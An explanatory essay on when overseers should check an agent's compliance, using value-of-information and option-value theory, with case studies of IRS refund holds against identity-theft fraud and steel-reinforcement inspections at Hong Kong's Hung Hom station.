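# When to observe an agent: the timing of checks on compliance with constraints

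## What an observation is worth, and when it comes too late

A compliance check is an observation an overseer makes to find out whether an agent keeps to a constraint. The agent may be a person, a firm, a state or a software system. The constraint is any rule on what the agent may do, and the overseer is whoever checks and can act on the result. Tax offices, building inspectors, arms-control bodies and developers of AI models all make such checks, and all face the same timing problem. Early on there is often little to see, and conclusive evidence may appear only after the agent has acted, when the money has gone or the concrete has set and the overseer can do much less about it.

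The value of a check depends on when its result arrives as well as on how accurate it is. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, has a measure of what a result is worth to someone who still has a choice to make. Environmental economics has a theory of when to delay an irreversible choice. Together they cover much of what an overseer needs to know about timing, although economists developed the theory of delay for decisions about forests and valleys rather than compliance.

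### The value of information

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from knowing an observation's result before deciding. To compute it, take the expected loss of the best decision without the result, and subtract the expected loss when the decision-maker sees the result first and then chooses. Write d for the decision, z for the unknown state of the world, L(d, z) for the loss, o for the result and E for an expected value. Then

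V = min_d E[L(d, z)] − E_o[ min_d E[L(d, z) | o] ]

The first term uses a single choice for every state of the world, while the second lets the choice depend on the result of the observation, which is the source of any gain. V excludes the cost of observing, which the decision-maker subtracts afterwards. V is never negative, because she can always ignore what she learns, and it is zero if she would make the same choice regardless of the result.

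An observation can improve a decision only while that decision is still open. Suppose a traveller has to choose between a beach and a city, and finds out what the weather is like only after she has left. Before booking, she would pay something for a reliable forecast. Once she is on the beach, the same forecast has no value for choosing a destination, however accurate it is, though it might still help her decide whether to carry an umbrella that afternoon.

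The following example, with invented numbers, will serve for most of what comes next. An exporter (the agent) wants to ship a batch of a chemical, and a licensing authority (the overseer) can release the batch or refuse it. The constraint is a limit on a toxic impurity, and one batch in ten breaches it. In thousands of dollars:

- releasing a batch that breaches the limit costs 100;
- refusing a batch costs 5, whether or not it breaches the limit;
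- releasing a clean batch costs nothing;
- a laboratory test costs 1 and is right 90% of the time, on clean and contaminated batches alike.

Without the test, releasing the batch has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10, and refusing it has a loss of 5, so the authority should refuse, even though nine batches in ten are harmless.

Now let it test first. Of every hundred batches, ten breach the limit; the test catches nine of them and misses one. Of the ninety clean batches it passes eighty-one and sets off a false alarm, a result that indicates a breach where there is none, on nine. The authority releases the eighty-two batches that pass and refuses the eighteen that fail. The one missed breach costs 100 and the eighteen refusals cost 90, which makes 190 per hundred batches, or 1.9 each. The value of information is 5 − 1.9 = 3.1. After the fee of 1, the authority is better off by 2.1 a batch.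 It gets this from a test whose alarms are wrong half the time. (A perfect test would have a value of 4.5, so the errors cost 1.4.)

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, a paper about software agents that act on stored information, that a check does not, on average, make a fixed act safer. Suppose the authority were going to release every batch regardless of the test. A pass would lower its expected loss on that batch from 10 to about 1.2, and a fail would raise it to 50. Weighted by how often each happens, the average is 0.82 × 1.22 + 0.18 × 50 = 10, the same as before the test. An overseer who scored checks by how much they reduced the risk of a fixed act would therefore find that no check is ever worth a fee. The whole gain of 3.1 comes from the authority's readiness to release some batches and refuse others depending on the result.

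### Timing and the point of no return

For the result to change a decision, the decision must still be open. Three quantities settle whether it is. The point of no return is the moment after which a given set of responses can no longer prevent the harm. The detection delay is the time from making the observation to having a result the overseer can use, and the response time is what the overseer then needs in order to act effectively. A check begun at time t can prevent the harm only if

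t + detection delay + response time ≤ point of no return.

The last useful moment to begin a check is the point of no return minus the detection delay and the response time.

Suppose the exporter's ship sails on day 10, the laboratory takes three days, and the authority needs one more day to get its decision to the port. The last useful day to draw a sample is day 6. A sample drawn on day 7 is just as informative about the batch, but the order based on it reaches the port on day 11, after the ship has sailed. A more accurate test can be less useful for the same reason. A foreign laboratory that is right 99% of the time but takes eight days would have to start on day 1. If the exporter does not finish making the batch until day 3, that test can never stop a shipment on this timetable.

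The point of no return depends on both the harm and the available responses. Suppose somebody drops a one-kilogram ball from a height of twenty metres, and we want to catch it in a net before it hits the ground about two seconds later. The ball gains 9.8 metres per second of speed with every second of fall. A net that tears at a momentum above 4.9 kilogram-metres per second can hold the ball only during the first half second, and a net twice as strong can hold it during the first full second. We therefore cannot find the point of no return first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy, because it depends partly on the net's strength. Much the same is true in the debate on AI risk, where the phrase means the day on which the people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their power to do so.

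The word "irreversible" poses a similar problem for lawyers. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, complained that the idea remains poorly defined, since time runs in one direction and any loss is in a sense irreversible. Tying the point of no return to a list of responses avoids some of this problem. If the authority can order a ship back by radio during its first two days at sea, the point of no return moves from day 10 to day 12, and the last useful moment moves from day 6 to day 8. A single date is still a simplification, because responses often become less effective gradually. For example, a late order to turn back may save only half the cargo's customers.

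An overseer can also delay the point of no return by holding the agent back. If keeping the ship in port costs 0.5 a day, the test's net gain of 2.1 is used up after 2.1 / 0.5 = 4.2 days. A sample drawn on day 9 requires a three-day hold, which costs 1.5 and leaves a gain of 0.6. A five-day hold would cost 2.5, so the authority would do better to refuse the batch without testing it.

A rule that no ship may sail until the test result is in makes the test a prior check, meaning that the overseer must have the result before the agent may go on. Such a rule guarantees that the timing condition is met, so only the drawbacks of waiting are left to debate. A later audit happens after the act and so cannot prevent it, though it may have other uses.

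Often nobody knows the delays or the deadline exactly. If the result arrives in time only with probability q, and the authority must refuse the batch when it doesn't, the value of the test falls from 3.1 to 3.1q. The test is then not worth a fee of 1 if q is below about a third. This applies to a batch the authority can still refuse. The position is worse when the harm goes ahead unless somebody steps in to stop it.

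The economists Anthony Fisher and Michael Hanemann studied such a case in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (1986), which considers lakes that take in nutrients from sewage. Beyond some critical period, continued pollution sets off changes that later controls cannot undo, and the regulator may not know when that period falls. As the nutrients build up, algae spread and large fish such as trout decline. The trout may never return, even after the water clears, because a less desirable species has taken their place. Here failing to act is what causes the irreversible damage. If the regulator controls pollution and then learns that the lake was in no danger, she can allow it again, but controls that come after the damage do not bring the trout back. Fisher and Hanemann suggested studying changes lower in the food chain as a leading indicator of what will happen to the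 fish. The suggestion applies well beyond lakes. A count of trout is the strongest evidence about trout, but a weaker sign that comes earlier may be worth more, because a regulator who waits for the count to collapse has waited too long to use it.

### How the stakes decide whether to check

So far a breach has cost 100. Let it cost θ instead, and keep everything else as it was. The authority has three courses open to it, with these expected losses:

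- release the batch unchecked: 0.1θ;
- refuse it unchecked: 5;
- test it and follow the result: 1 + 0.9 + 0.01θ.

In the last line, 1 is the fee, 0.9 is the cost of refusing the 18% of batches that fail, and 0.01θ is the expected cost of the breaches that the test misses, which occur in one batch in a hundred. Testing is better than releasing when 0.09θ exceeds 1.9 (θ above about 21), and better than refusing when 0.01θ is less than 3.1 (θ below 310).

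| Cost of a breach | Best loss without the test | Loss with the result, before the fee | Value of information | Best course at a fee of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 (release) | 1.0 | 0 | release unchecked |
| 20 | 2.0 (release) | 1.1 | 0.9 | release unchecked |
| 50 | 5.0 (either) | 1.4 | 3.6 | test |
| 100 | 5.0 (refuse) | 1.9 | 3.1 | test |
| 300 | 5.0 (refuse) | 3.9 | 1.1 | test |
| 400 | 5.0 (refuse) | 4.9 | 0.1 | refuse unchecked |
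| 1,000 | 5.0 (refuse) | 5.0 | 0 | refuse unchecked |

Wang and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. If the chance of a breach, the loss from refusing and the accuracy of a single check are fixed, there are two thresholds for the loss from a breach. The overseer should let the agent go ahead unchecked below the lower threshold, check between the two, and refuse without checking above the upper one. The middle range disappears if the loss from checking is too large.

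Their proof also shows when even a free check is worthless. After a failed test, the chance that the batch breaches the limit is one half. If a breach costs less than 10, releasing a failed batch has an expected loss below 5, so the authority would still release it. After a passed test, the chance is 1 in 82. If a breach costs more than 410, releasing a passed batch has an expected loss above 5, so the authority would still refuse it. Outside the range from 10 to 410, no result can change the authority's decision. The value of information is highest at 50, where releasing and refusing are equally good without a test.

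A check can become useless just when a breach would do the most harm, although many people's instinct would be to test the most dangerous batches hardest. This happens because the test makes errors. A pass lowers the chance of a breach from 10% to about 1.2%, and the remaining 1.2% depends on the test's accuracy, so it doesn't shrink as the stakes rise. The expected loss from approving a batch that passed therefore grows in proportion to θ, until it exceeds the loss from refusing the batch. Beyond that point, the authority would refuse the batch even if it passed, so it would have no reason to pay for the test.

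A more accurate test raises the limit. At the same fee, a test that was right 99% of the time would make checking better than refusing up to a cost of 3,460. With a perfect test, there is no upper limit as long as the fee is below 4.5, the cost of refusing multiplied by the chance that the batch is clean.

Repeating a test can be worthwhile even when a single test is not, so judging checks one at a time can mislead. Suppose a breach costs 1,000. The table shows that one test is then worthless, but the authority could test each batch that passes a second time and release only those that pass both tests. If the errors of the two tests are independent, 73% of batches pass both, and only one in a thousand of all batches is a missed breach. The average cost is 1.82 for fees, 1.35 for refusals and 1 for missed breaches, a total of 4.17 compared with 5 for refusing outright. Wang and colleagues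 built a two-step lookahead into their method because two checks can together change a decision that neither would change alone. Independence is a strong assumption, though, since tests on two samples from the same corner of the same drum are likely to err together, in which case the second test adds very little.

Two of the model's assumptions are open to doubt. It holds the cost of refusing at 5 while the cost of a breach rises without limit. In practice, very dangerous acts often also have large benefits, so refusing them costs more. If the chemical were a scarce medicine and refusing a batch cost 50, the upper threshold would rise from 310 to 4,000, and a single imperfect test would be worth having at stakes between those two figures. The model also treats the chance of a breach as fixed, although an exporter who expects a test may well take more care.

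Delay narrows the middle range of breach costs, where testing is worthwhile, from both ends. A four-day hold that costs 0.5 a day raises the full cost of checking from 1 to 3, and the authority should then test only if a breach costs between about 43 and 110. If the hold lasts longer than 5.2 days, testing isn't worthwhile at any breach cost.

### Waiting before an irreversible choice

During a hold in port, the authority waits for a result it has ordered. Sometimes the overseer can instead do nothing for a while and let information come in, a case economists have studied closely. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry, in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, separately worked out how the prospect of learning more should affect an irreversible decision. They considered whether to develop a piece of wild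 land, a decision with the same structure as whether to let an agent go ahead.

Suppose a planner can dam a valley this year or next. The numbers here are again invented. Building now brings a benefit of 10 in the first year. After that the dam is worth either 60 or −40, depending on how valuable the untouched valley turns out to have been. Both outcomes are equally likely, and by next year the planner will know which is true. If she builds now, the expected value is 10 + 30 − 20 = 20. That is above zero, so a conventional comparison of building now with never building would favor the dam. If she waits, she gives up the 10 but builds only if the dam will be worth 60, so the expected value is 0.5 × 60 = 30. Waiting is therefore better than building now by 10.

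The advantage of waiting disappears if no new information arrives. A planner who waits a year and learns nothing faces the same gamble as before, now worth only 30 − 20 = 10, and she has lost the first year's benefit. Fisher (1997) states in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that postponement has value only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. The chapter on the subject in the OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* likewise warns that we gain nothing by delay where it cannot resolve our ignorance. Anyone who advises waiting until we know more should therefore say where the information will come from.

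For the planner who has decided to wait, the news is worth 30 − 10 = 20. Economists call this amount the quasi-option value, and in Fisher's notation it is

E[max{B(0, z), B(1, z)}] − max{E[B(0, z)], E[B(1, z)]}

where B is the later benefit, 1 stands for building, 0 for leaving the valley alone, and z is the unknown value of the valley. This is the value of information from the start of the section, with benefits to make large in place of losses to make small. It comes with a condition attached, namely that the planner has not already built. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the Concept of Option Value*, pointed out that it differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. In the example that value is only 10, because a planner who expected no news would not have waited; she would have built at once and had her 20.

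The quasi-option value differs from the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck defined for business investment, although Fisher believed he had proved them equal. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, showed the difference, following an earlier correction by other economists. The quasi-option value is what learning is worth once one has postponed (20 in the example), while Dixit and Pindyck's value is what one gains by postponing minus what one gives up (10). An overseer who mistook the quasi-option value for the net benefit of waiting would wait too often. Traeger gives an exact rule, under which one should act now only if the net value of acting now rather than never exceeds the quasi-option value plus what the chance to act later would be worth without any news. For the dam, the value of acting now is 20, which is less than 20 + 10, so the planner should wait.

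An irreversible act can still be right. If the dam's first-year benefit were 25 instead of 10, building now would be worth 35 and waiting 30, so the planner should build at once and accept the risk of regret. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defended Arrow and Fisher against a critic on nearly this point, quoting the original article to show that it had never claimed otherwise. Irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting, and the planner then weighs the reduced benefits against the costs as usual.

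The same note distinguished information that arrives, or that a researcher can find, while the act is on hold from information that comes only from acting. Biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without felling the forest, but an oil company has to drill to find out whether a structure off the California coast holds oil in commercial quantities. When information comes only from acting, one learns nothing by waiting, and the prospect of learning strengthens the case for acting at least a little. How little depends on how much one learns from a small trial. Similarly, an overseer who suspects that a breach will show only when the agent acts learns nothing by holding the agent back. She might instead allow a trial small enough that its worst outcome is bearable, provided that a trial of that size would reveal the breach.

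Waiting can also do harm. In the OECD chapter's example of global warming, postponing controls avoids spending money that can't be recovered, but it lets the warming continue, which may also be irreversible. There is little evidence on how much the quasi-option value matters in practice. The chapter reports a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, which found that uncertainty justified more conservation but had a considerably smaller effect than ordinary questions about how to value a forest. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

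### What a late result can still do

A result that arrives after the point of no return for one response may still be in time for another. Once the exporter's ship has sailed, the authority can no longer keep the batch in port, but it may still be able to warn the buyers before they open the drums. After that, it may still be able to treat the people who fell ill. Each response has its own deadline and response time, so the overseer has to apply the timing condition to each one separately. Repair is usually partial. The OECD chapter notes that a forest cleared for farming can grow back as a secondary forest that looks much like the old one but has a different ecology. When comparing a late audit with a prior check, an overseer should use the harm that repair would actually remove, minus the cost of the repair.

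A late result can also inform the next decision. Suppose that four exporters in five are careful and breach the limit in one batch out of forty, while the fifth breaches it in two batches out of five. The average is still one in ten. The authority lets an exporter's first batch go out and audits it afterwards with perfect accuracy. If the audit finds a breach, the exporter is probably one of the careless ones, and the chance of a breach in its next batch rises to 32.5%. If a breach causes a loss of 100, the authority should then refuse that batch without testing it. If the audit finds no breach, the chance falls to 7.5% and testing remains the best course. On average, the audit reduces the expected loss on the next batch from 2.9 to about 2.8. This gain is small, so a late audit is worthwhile only if it costs little or many more batches will follow. If no more batches will follow, the overseer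 cannot use the result.

The remaining use of a late result lies in the agent's expectation of it. Let g be the agent's gain from a breach, q the chance that the overseer detects it, and F the penalty. An agent who knows these numbers and cares only about the average outcome will keep to the constraint if

q × F ≥ g.

An audit after the act cannot stop a breach, but the prospect of it may still deter one. Suppose the exporter saves 20 by skipping a purification step. The authority audits one shipment in four with a test that catches nine breaches in ten, so the probability q of catching a breach is 0.225, and the penalty must be at least 89 to deter it.

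False alarms increase the penalty needed to deter a breach, because deterrence depends on how much the breach raises the chance of being punished. If an overseer punishes the innocent nearly as often as the guilty, a given penalty deters little. Suppose the same test wrongly condemns one clean batch in ten. An honest exporter then has a 0.025 chance of being penalized on each shipment. A breach raises that chance by 0.2, so the penalty has to be at least 100.

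The condition also assumes that the overseer can collect F. If the exporter's whole business is worth 50, a fine of 100 takes only 50 from it, and raising the fine further adds no deterrence. The authority could audit more often instead, but with the same test it would have to audit half of all shipments to make a collectable penalty of 50 outweigh a gain of 20. No frequency of audits is enough to deter an exporter that has no assets or is in a country whose courts will not enforce the fine. Audits also have to be fast enough, because a company that can pay out its money and dissolve itself within six months can escape punishment if the audit takes a year.

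## Tax refunds paid before the wage records arrive

Most American employees have tax withheld from each paycheck, and those who have paid too much by the end of the year file a return to get the difference back. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) sends out these refunds every spring. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026), an independent office within the IRS, counted more than 90 million in the 2026 season. The agent here is whoever files the return, and the constraint is that the claim must be true and in the filer's own name. The IRS can check the wages on a return against Form W-2, on which the employer reports the wages it paid and the tax it withheld. For years the IRS made this check months after it had sent the refund.

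### How thieves used the gap

The sequence below comes from GAO's *Identity Theft* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

1. By January 31 the employer gave the employee a copy of the W-2. The employee copied the figures onto a tax return, and anyone who filed electronically did not have to send the form itself.
2. Many people filed in February. The IRS checked that the name matched the Social Security number, ran filters that looked for signs of fraud, corrected obvious errors and paid. Early in the 2014 season this took 9.6 days on average.
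3. The employer sent its own copy of the W-2 to the Social Security Administration (SSA), by the end of February on paper or by March 31 electronically. The SSA verified the data and passed them to the IRS.
4. In July the IRS began to match W-2s with returns.

A thief who had somebody's name and Social Security number could invent a job, wages and a large amount of withheld tax, and file a return before the real taxpayer did. If he filed on February 1, he could expect the money around February 11. The employer's records might not reach the government for another seven weeks, and the IRS would not look at them for almost five months. Often the first sign of the fraud came when the IRS rejected the victim's own return as a duplicate.

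For the 2013 filing season, the IRS estimated that identity thieves tried to claim $29.4 billion in refunds. It believed it had stopped or recovered $24.2 billion and paid out $5.2 billion. GAO cautioned that nobody knows the full extent of the fraud, because the IRS could count a fraudulent payment only if something later exposed it, such as a duplicate return, a mismatch with an employer's records or a criminal investigation. The IRS had no estimate for the rest. Its figures were also too high in some respects, since some of the mismatched returns may have been honest and the recovered money included other kinds of refund fraud.

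The $24.2 billion shows how much the IRS could do without W-2s. Its filters relied on weaker signs that were available before payment, such as many refunds going to one bank account. By 2016 the IRS put its losses to identity thieves at at least $1.68 billion, according to GAO's *Tax Fraud and Noncompliance* (2018). The estimation methods changed between those years, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but the fall came before the reform that made most W-2s available early.

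### An earlier deadline and a later payment

Congress made that reform in the Protecting Americans from Tax Hikes Act of 2015, or PATH Act, and it took effect in 2017. Employers now have to send W-2s to the SSA by January 31. The IRS cannot pay a refund before February 15 to anyone who claims the Earned Income Tax Credit or the Additional Child Tax Credit. These credits go mainly to lower-income families and can exceed the tax a family owes.

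The new deadline gets W-2s to the IRS sooner, and the hold delays the irreversible step of paying the refund. Either would have done much less alone. Without the hold, the IRS would still have paid the earliest filers before it had their W-2s. Under the old deadline, most of the forms would still have been missing when the hold ended on February 15.

The Act left fifteen days between the two dates, and the IRS used up much of that time getting W-2s into its computers. The SSA sent the forms every day, but the IRS loaded them once a week, and loading could take three days or more. A form that just missed one load might therefore be unusable for ten days, so an employer who filed after about February 5 could be too late to affect a refund due for release on February 15.

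*2017 Filing Season* (Lucas-Judy, 2017), GAO's testimony to Congress that April, reported that the IRS had received over 214 million W-2s by mid-February, 125% more than a year earlier. Together, the forms and the hold had allowed the IRS to flag about 162,000 suspicious returns that its other filters had missed, with claims totaling $863 million. By the time GAO published its full report the following January, the IRS had cleared about 150,000 of these returns, or 93%, and released $797 million. It had confirmed fraud in about 12,000 and kept $65 million. The amount flagged was about 13 times the amount kept, so judging the hold by the first figure would have greatly overstated its benefit.

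The IRS also released most of the held refunds without verifying them. Of the 13.4 million returns under the hold, it had verified the wages on 35% by February 14 and failed to verify those on 58%. The returns it failed to verify claimed $38.4 billion. GAO attributed this to missing W-2 data. About 260,000 employers missed the deadline, which delayed 7.9 million forms. About 23 million forms came on paper, and the SSA did not begin to pass those on until March.

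Missing forms can hardly be the whole explanation, though. By February 13, the IRS had 210.9 million W-2s, about 83% of those the SSA received that year. A worker with two jobs needs two forms, which accounts for some of the difference. Another part may come from returns that the IRS first checked in January, when it had few forms to compare them with. Lucas-Judy reported that the IRS rechecked about a million returns during the hold, a small share of the total. If the January checks did contribute, faster computers might have achieved some of what a longer hold would.

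Getting W-2s earlier also helped honest filers. Fraud filters had selected more than 700,000 electronic returns for review, and the wage data allowed the IRS to drop about 321,000 of them from review, so those filers got their refunds sooner.

Even when a W-2 arrives on time, the IRS can use it to check only part of a claim. Both credits also depend on where a child lives and how the child is related to the claimant, which employers don't report. The IRS estimated that $16.2 billion of the $68 billion it paid in Earned Income Tax Credit in fiscal 2017 was improper. Waiting for W-2s can prevent only the improper payments that involve false wages.

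### What two more weeks would be worth

The IRS already had the power to hold refunds for longer, and to hold everyone's. After the first season it estimated how much money it could have protected by doing so. GAO gives these figures, in millions of dollars:

| Refunds held | Until February 15 | Until March 1 | Gain from the later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims for the two credits | 65 | 533 | 468 |
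| All refunds | 100 | 895 | 795 |
| Gain from holding everyone | 35 | 362 | |

The existing hold protected $65 million, and the other amounts are estimates of what the IRS could have protected under different rules. Extending the hold to everyone until February 15 seems to protect too little money to justify the delay. About 22.1 million people had filed by then without claiming either credit, so the extra $35 million is about $1.60 per delayed refund. Holding the credit claimants' refunds for two more weeks looks much better. It could have protected $468 million, or about $35 for each of the 13.4 million refunds already under the hold.

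That figure is too high because a hold until March 1 would also apply to people who file in the second half of February. The IRS's estimate includes the fraud in their returns, but the 13.4 million excludes them. An earlier IRS analysis followed a fixed group, the 35.7 million returns of all kinds filed before February 15. The suspicious refunds the IRS could identify among them rose from $1.47 billion on February 15 to $2.87 billion on March 1 and $3.18 billion on March 8. The first two weeks of extra waiting added $1.4 billion, and the third added only $0.3 billion. If the money protected rose in the same proportion as the money flagged, two more weeks would add about $62 million to the original $65 million, or less than $5 for each early claimant. Most of the $468 million would then come from people who filed later, or from changes in the IRS's method.

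But delaying refunds costs honest filers money. The unverified refunds averaged about $4,900. At illustrative rates of 24% a year on credit card debt and 4% on savings, a two-week delay costs a family about $45 if it meant to pay off a credit card, and less than $8 if it meant to save the money. The loss for the family with credit card debt is more than even the generous estimate of $35.

Interest also doesn't measure the hardship of waiting for money needed at once. Before the change, about a third of low-income filers said that even a week's delay would hurt their finances, according to Tax Policy Center's *Delaying Tax Refunds Constrains Spending On Daily Living Expenses*. *High-frequency Spending Responses to the Earned Income Tax Credit* used the 2017 delay to measure how quickly claimants spend their refunds, and found that about 15 cents of each dollar went to shops and restaurants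 within two weeks. The wait can also last longer than the legal hold. In the first year, weekends and a public holiday meant that claimants might not have their money until the week of February 27, according to *Study* (2017), a news report from Washington University in St. Louis.

GAO argued in 2014 that the burden of a later refund date falls mainly in the first year, because refunds are twelve months apart again after that. This is a fair argument for a longer hold, since the protection recurs every year. But the burden can last longer for a family that borrows to get through the first gap and cannot repay the debt.

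A decision on the extra two weeks needs more than the IRS's estimates. The longer hold is worth having if

(1 − r) × P > N × c + M × k + S

where P is the extra fraud it stops, r the share of that money the IRS would have recovered anyway, N the number of honest filers it delays, c the average cost of the delay to each, M the number of extra false alarms, k the cost of each one, and S the cost of reviewing the suspicious returns. The sum treats a dollar lost by a poor family as equal to a dollar lost by the Treasury, and many people would give the family's dollar more weight.

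One of GAO's main criticisms was that the IRS had estimated P but had not fully assessed the burden on taxpayers. GAO also found that the IRS had no written plan or goals for its evaluation. The IRS had not reported how many refunds it had already paid to people outside the hold by the time W-2s showed those refunds were suspicious. Economists GAO consulted thought it might take more than one year of data to judge the effects.

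The IRS expected to flag $7.1 billion in refunds to protect $533 million by March 1. Some of the rest would be fraud that it had too few staff to pursue, but some would be frozen refunds that belonged to honest people. The number of these false alarms and the length of the delays matter as much as the expected saving.

Once the IRS has verified a return, the wage check gives no reason to hold the refund for another two weeks. Releasing verified refunds on February 15 and holding only the rest would have spared 4.7 million early claimants the extra wait, with little added fraud.

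### Paying first and recovering later

The case for paying first rests on the honesty of most filers. In 2017 the IRS held 13.4 million refunds and confirmed fraud in about 12,000 returns as a result, roughly one in 1,100. IRS officials also argued against holding refunds beyond what the law required, partly because doing so would strain the economy and the agency's telephone lines. The government owes interest on late refunds only from 45 days after the return was due, which is long after March 1. The Treasury therefore pays no interest on a short hold, and filers bear the cost of the wait.

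The main reason to delay refunds is that the IRS can't easily get the money back. GAO found that recovery is difficult and sometimes impossible, because thieves often spend or transfer a refund at once. A bank can still reject a suspicious deposit, or return the money if it is still in the account, so the last chance to recover a refund comes slightly after payment. Banks returned $214.8 million in the first five months of 2014, about 4% of the $5.2 billion the IRS estimated it had paid to identity thieves in the previous season. This comparison is rough because the figures cover different years and the recoveries include other kinds of fraud.

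Later penalties don't deter much here either, because the IRS often doesn't know who the thief is. It has better prospects with people who file in their own names but leave out some of their wages, because it can check their returns against wage records after the filing season and send a bill. In a pilot that began in 2019, it wrote to some of them about the mismatch, and enough corrected their returns to produce a net gain in revenue. But for 2008 to 2010, the IRS estimated that people failed to pay $458 billion in tax a year on time, and it expected to recover only $52 billion of that, about 11%, through late payments and enforcement.

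Paying first also harms honest taxpayers. When a fraudulent return gets through, the person whose identity was stolen has to sort out the account with the IRS. This now takes about 18 months, according to *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity Theft* (2026), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS. By contrast, people whose returns the filters stopped in 2023 and 2024 waited an average of 13 days after proving their identity. That average excludes the time they took to prove it, which TIGTA did not measure. Far more people also go through this check than fall victim to identity theft.

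### The rules in 2025 and 2026

*2026 Filing season statistics* (IRS, 2026) shows that the February 15 hold still applied in 2026. The IRS never moved the date for everyone. According to GAO's later notes on *Tax Fraud and Noncompliance*, it began holding higher-risk returns past February 15 until a W-2 arrived in 2019, and extended this to risky returns that claimed neither credit in 2020. It chose this approach partly to spare other filers the longer hold, although it never fully assessed the cost to taxpayers. Congress has meanwhile reduced the number of paper forms by requiring employers to file electronically if they submit ten or more returns a year, down from 250.

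The filters still stop many honest people. From 2024 to November 2025, they selected 7.5 million returns. The IRS had confirmed 329,000 of these as identity theft, protecting $7.0 billion. TIGTA found that 52% of the returns selected in 2024 were legitimate. GAO's *Taxpayer Identity Verification* (2025) reports an IRS estimate that billions of dollars in fraudulent payments still get through each year. The $9.1 billion it cites for fiscal 2024 covers tax and financial crimes in general, so it is not comparable with the $5.2 billion for 2013.

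For the 2026 season, the IRS suspended suspect returns for longer so that it could consider more of the records from employers and other payers. TIGTA's *Interim Results of the 2026 Filing Season* (2026) reports that by the end of February the IRS had stopped $613 million in refunds under known fraud schemes, compared with $908 million a year earlier. IRS managers attributed the fall in the number of fraudulent returns identified to the longer suspensions. If they are right, a count at the end of February is weak evidence of whether the change is working, because many cases are still open. The Taxpayer Advocate Service listed suspended returns among the causes of delayed refunds that season.

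The old gap remains for other kinds of income. Companies that pay pensions or gambling winnings have until March 31 to report them, on Forms 1099-R and W-2G. In the 2024 season the IRS lacked the matching form for about 15 million of the 20 million returns that reported pension income on a 1099-R, and those 15 million returns claimed over $46 billion in refunds. The IRS estimates that earlier deadlines for these and certain other forms could protect $944 million over ten years. In May 2026 TIGTA recommended that the IRS work with the Treasury to ask Congress for the earlier deadlines, and the IRS agreed. Earlier deadlines would burden the companies that file the forms but would not make honest filers wait longer for their refunds.

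## Steel reinforcement inspected before the concrete is poured

The IRS has to wait for its evidence, but on a building site the evidence is available early and the next stage of work covers it. Concrete bears pressure well but cracks when pulled, so builders lay steel bars inside it to take the pull. To continue one bar with another, steel fixers either overlap the two or screw both into a threaded sleeve called a coupler. The strength of a screwed joint depends on how far the bars go in. An inspector can judge this before the pour by counting the threads still showing, but checking it afterwards requires breaking open the concrete.

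### Hold points and witness points

Construction contracts require work to stop for inspection at fixed stages. A hold point is a prior check in which the contractor may not proceed until an inspector has examined the work and signed for it. At a witness point, the contractor must invite the inspector but may carry on if she doesn't come.

If the inspector is late to a hold point, the workers and the concrete lorries wait for her. At a witness point, the work goes on without her and she misses the chance to look. This matters little for a coat of paint, which she can examine the following week. But she can't look at reinforcing steel once concrete covers it, so contracts put a hold point before the pour.

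A hold point just before the pour can come too late for some of the steel. A thick slab contains several layers of bars, and the upper layers hide the lower ones, so inspectors need to check the bottom layer before workers lay the next one. At Hung Hom station in Hong Kong, inspectors found three loose bars in a lower layer, but nobody could screw them in before the pour, presumably because other steel was in the way.

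### The inspections at Hung Hom

Between 2013 and 2016 the contractor Leighton built an extension to Hung Hom station for a new railway, the Shatin to Central Link. The extension's core is a concrete box with two platform slabs, one above the other, between deep underground walls. The government paid for the link, and the MTR Corporation, a railway company, managed the project. In May 2018, about 18 months after Leighton finished the box, newspapers reported that workers had cut the threads off steel bars to fake their connections. The government appointed a Commission of Inquiry, whose findings are in *Final Report of Commission of Inquiry into the Construction Works* (Hartmann and Hansford, 2020).

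The contract required Leighton to present finished work to MTR using a Request for Inspection, Survey and Check (RISC) form. The two hold points that mattered for the concrete were an inspection of the steel and a final check before the pour. The government monitored MTR under an approach known as "check the checker". It paid a consultant about HK$180 million to monitor the whole link, but the consultant's duties did not include supervising the site.

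In January 2019 the government announced that many RISC forms were missing for the tunnels and train sidings that Leighton had built next to the station. Hartmann and Hansford give these numbers:

| Location | Inspection | Forms required | Forms missing | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North approach tunnels | Steel | 64 | 43 | 67% |
| | Before the pour | 59 | 46 | 78% |
| South approach tunnels | Steel | 42 | 19 | 45% |
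| | Before the pour | 44 | 17 | 39% |
| Train sidings | Steel | 659 | 372 | 56% |
| | Before the pour | 611 | 267 | 44% |

Of 1,479 forms, 764 (52%) were missing. Some may have been lost, and photographs, site diaries and WhatsApp messages show that important inspections took place despite the missing forms. But Leighton never filled in many of the forms, and it poured the concrete anyway. If the contractor can proceed without a signature, a hold point is in practice a witness point. Leighton cited the pressure of work and a cumbersome paper system. MTR did not insist on the forms because it wanted to seem collaborative and avoid delays.

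Staff at the two companies also wrote many records after the event, often inaccurately, and these led to serious errors in MTR's June 2018 report to the government. One checklist was dated 2017 but compiled in 2018. Both dates fell after Leighton had finished the slabs, so the checklist could not have been made before the pour.

Where inspectors did check the steel, they could have faults repaired easily. On December 15, 2015, an MTR inspector saw two severed pieces of threaded steel on the floor of the upper slab, near a cutting machine. He then found five bars with cut ends in the bottom layers, three of them not connected at all. Workers repaired them at once. Between September and December that year, Leighton's and MTR's staff found at least eight cut bars and had all of them repaired.

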